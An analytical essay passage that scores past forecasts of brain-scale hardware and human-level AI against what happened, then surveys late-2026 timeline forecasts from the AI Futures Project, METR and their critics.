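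Kurzweil's forecast for AI has held up better. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes his prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", and he repeated that date in a 2024 book. A computer passes the test if judges who exchange messages with it and with a person can't reliably tell which is which. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's bet on his prediction, with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, requires interviews lasting hours, which make it much harder for a computer to pass as human.

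Kurzweil could therefore be right about AI in 2029 even though his hardware forecast was wrong by a factor of 180.

### Forecasts of brain-scale machines

In 2007, Alfred Zollar, who ran IBM's Tivoli software business, predicted that supercomputers would do a quadrillion calculations a second by 2010, giving us "computing capacity that operates at the same speed as the human brain" (Modha 2007, *Computers to rival humans, predicts IBM exec*). IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, two years early. Whether it matched a brain depends on which estimate of the brain's computing speed is used. A quadrillion calculations a second is equal to Carlsmith's central estimate, ten times Moravec's and a tenth of Kurzweil's. Zollar was talking only about speed, so he made no claim about AI to check.

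In 2009, Modha forecast when a machine would be fast enough to simulate a human cortex in real time. Machines reached that speed three years later than he predicted, and IBM's group did not run the simulation then. SyNAPSE's brain-scale goal had no date, so its timing can't be checked.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough hardware to simulate a brain's spiking neurons, which they thought would require 10^18 FLOP/s. Grace reports that they got 2019 by extending the price trend for supercomputers and 2042 by extending the one for ordinary computers. The 2019 date was far too early. In 2025, $1 million would have bought 500 RTX 5090s at their launch price, with a combined peak of 5.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a nineteenth of the target. At the usual rate of improvement, $1 million of hardware would reach the target in about 2035, so the 2042 date may prove too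 pessimistic.

| Forecast | Hardware claim | AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | 10^18 FLOP/s came about 18 months late, and 10^20 by 2030 is very unlikely in double precision | Most likely year missed, range open until 2036 |
| Legg, 2011 | None | Proto-AGI came late and incomplete |
| Moravec, late 1990s and 2008 | Held for graphics-card speed, failed for memory and general instructions | Open until 2050 |
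| Kurzweil | Failed | Open until 2029, depends on the Turing test's rules |
| Zollar, 2007 | Held, two years early | None |
| Modha, 2009 | Speed came three years late | None |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2019 failed, 2042 is open | None |

### Would a correct date show that the reasoning was right?

A correct date would be weak evidence on its own, because so many people have predicted AI about 20 years ahead, and if people in every decade do this, some of them will eventually be right. Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. The most common were for 15 to 25 years in the future, and experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from earlier ones that had already failed. Legg's mean was 19 years away when he published it. To his credit, he has kept roughly the same date for 17 years.

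Moravec expected that AI would not arrive until $1,000 machines were powerful enough to run it, because he thought nobody would waste a supercomputer on imitating a person. Companies have instead spent billions of dollars on data centres to train AI, and home computers mostly run models that somebody else trained. If AI surpasses people before 2050, companies will probably have developed it in a way that Moravec considered uneconomic.

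Legg has a stronger case. International Business Times UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) reports him saying that he took two ideas from a Kurzweil book he read in 2001. Computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. This would give researchers a strong incentive to look for algorithms that could use both, and he thought they would probably find them. This fairly describes how deep learning developed, whether the computing is in homes or data centres.

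He was less accurate about the details. In 2009 he concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. But the fastest supercomputer that year would have needed about 380 years to train GPT-4. Better algorithms than anyone had at the time might have needed less computing.

Legg also expected neuroscience to guide the design of AGI, especially what it had revealed about how the brain learns from rewards. As candidates for the role of the cortex, he listed deep belief networks, slow feature analysis and several other methods that researchers might develop within ten years. Today's systems use multilayer networks and learn from rewards, but they are mostly based on transformers, which weren't invented until 2017 and don't copy the cortex.

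Grace proposed another test of the reasoning, which was to see what happened once computers were as powerful as a brain and cheaper than a worker. If nothing did, hardware could not be overwhelmingly important. On the lower estimates of the brain's computing power, computers have now reached that point without human-level AI appearing. At launch prices, enough RTX 5090s to match Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s cost about $190,000, or $7 an hour over three years, before electricity. A person with the same abilities would earn far more. The strongest hardware view, that human-level AI appears almost as soon as the computing is affordable, is therefore wrong unless the brain does much more computing than Kurzweil thought or memory is the limit.

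### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The detailed forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

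Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

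Hardware has a smaller role in these forecasts than in Moravec's. The group's model uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they use AI's performance so far to estimate how much effective compute is needed to automate coding. They can base this estimate on the length of coding tasks that AI completes, how much AI speeds up programmers, or AI companies' revenue. None of these methods uses an estimate of the brain's computing power. The simpler methods in the November update mostly extend trends in AI's research abilities and usefulness, and give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

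These forecasts can change quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 in November. The main reasons the forecasters gave were how fast AI was improving and how much it sped up research, rather than news about hardware.

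The METR report is hard for outsiders to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Ajeya Cotra, who created the biological anchors model and now works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". But she agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

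Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, which favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. Data on real work at OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts predict. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. The AI blogger Zvi is closer to the AI Futures Project's view. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

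Most forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. Experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also found that his own forecasts were too slow. But 18 months is a short test, and people who accurately predict the next benchmark result may not be as accurate about a date decades away.

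Some forecasts pool the judgments of many people, who each decide how much weight to give computing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and Metaculus, a forecasting website, both work this way. Metaculus's question about the first general AI system also requires the system to assemble a model car, so the date could depend on progress in robotics even if AI can already do most intellectual work.
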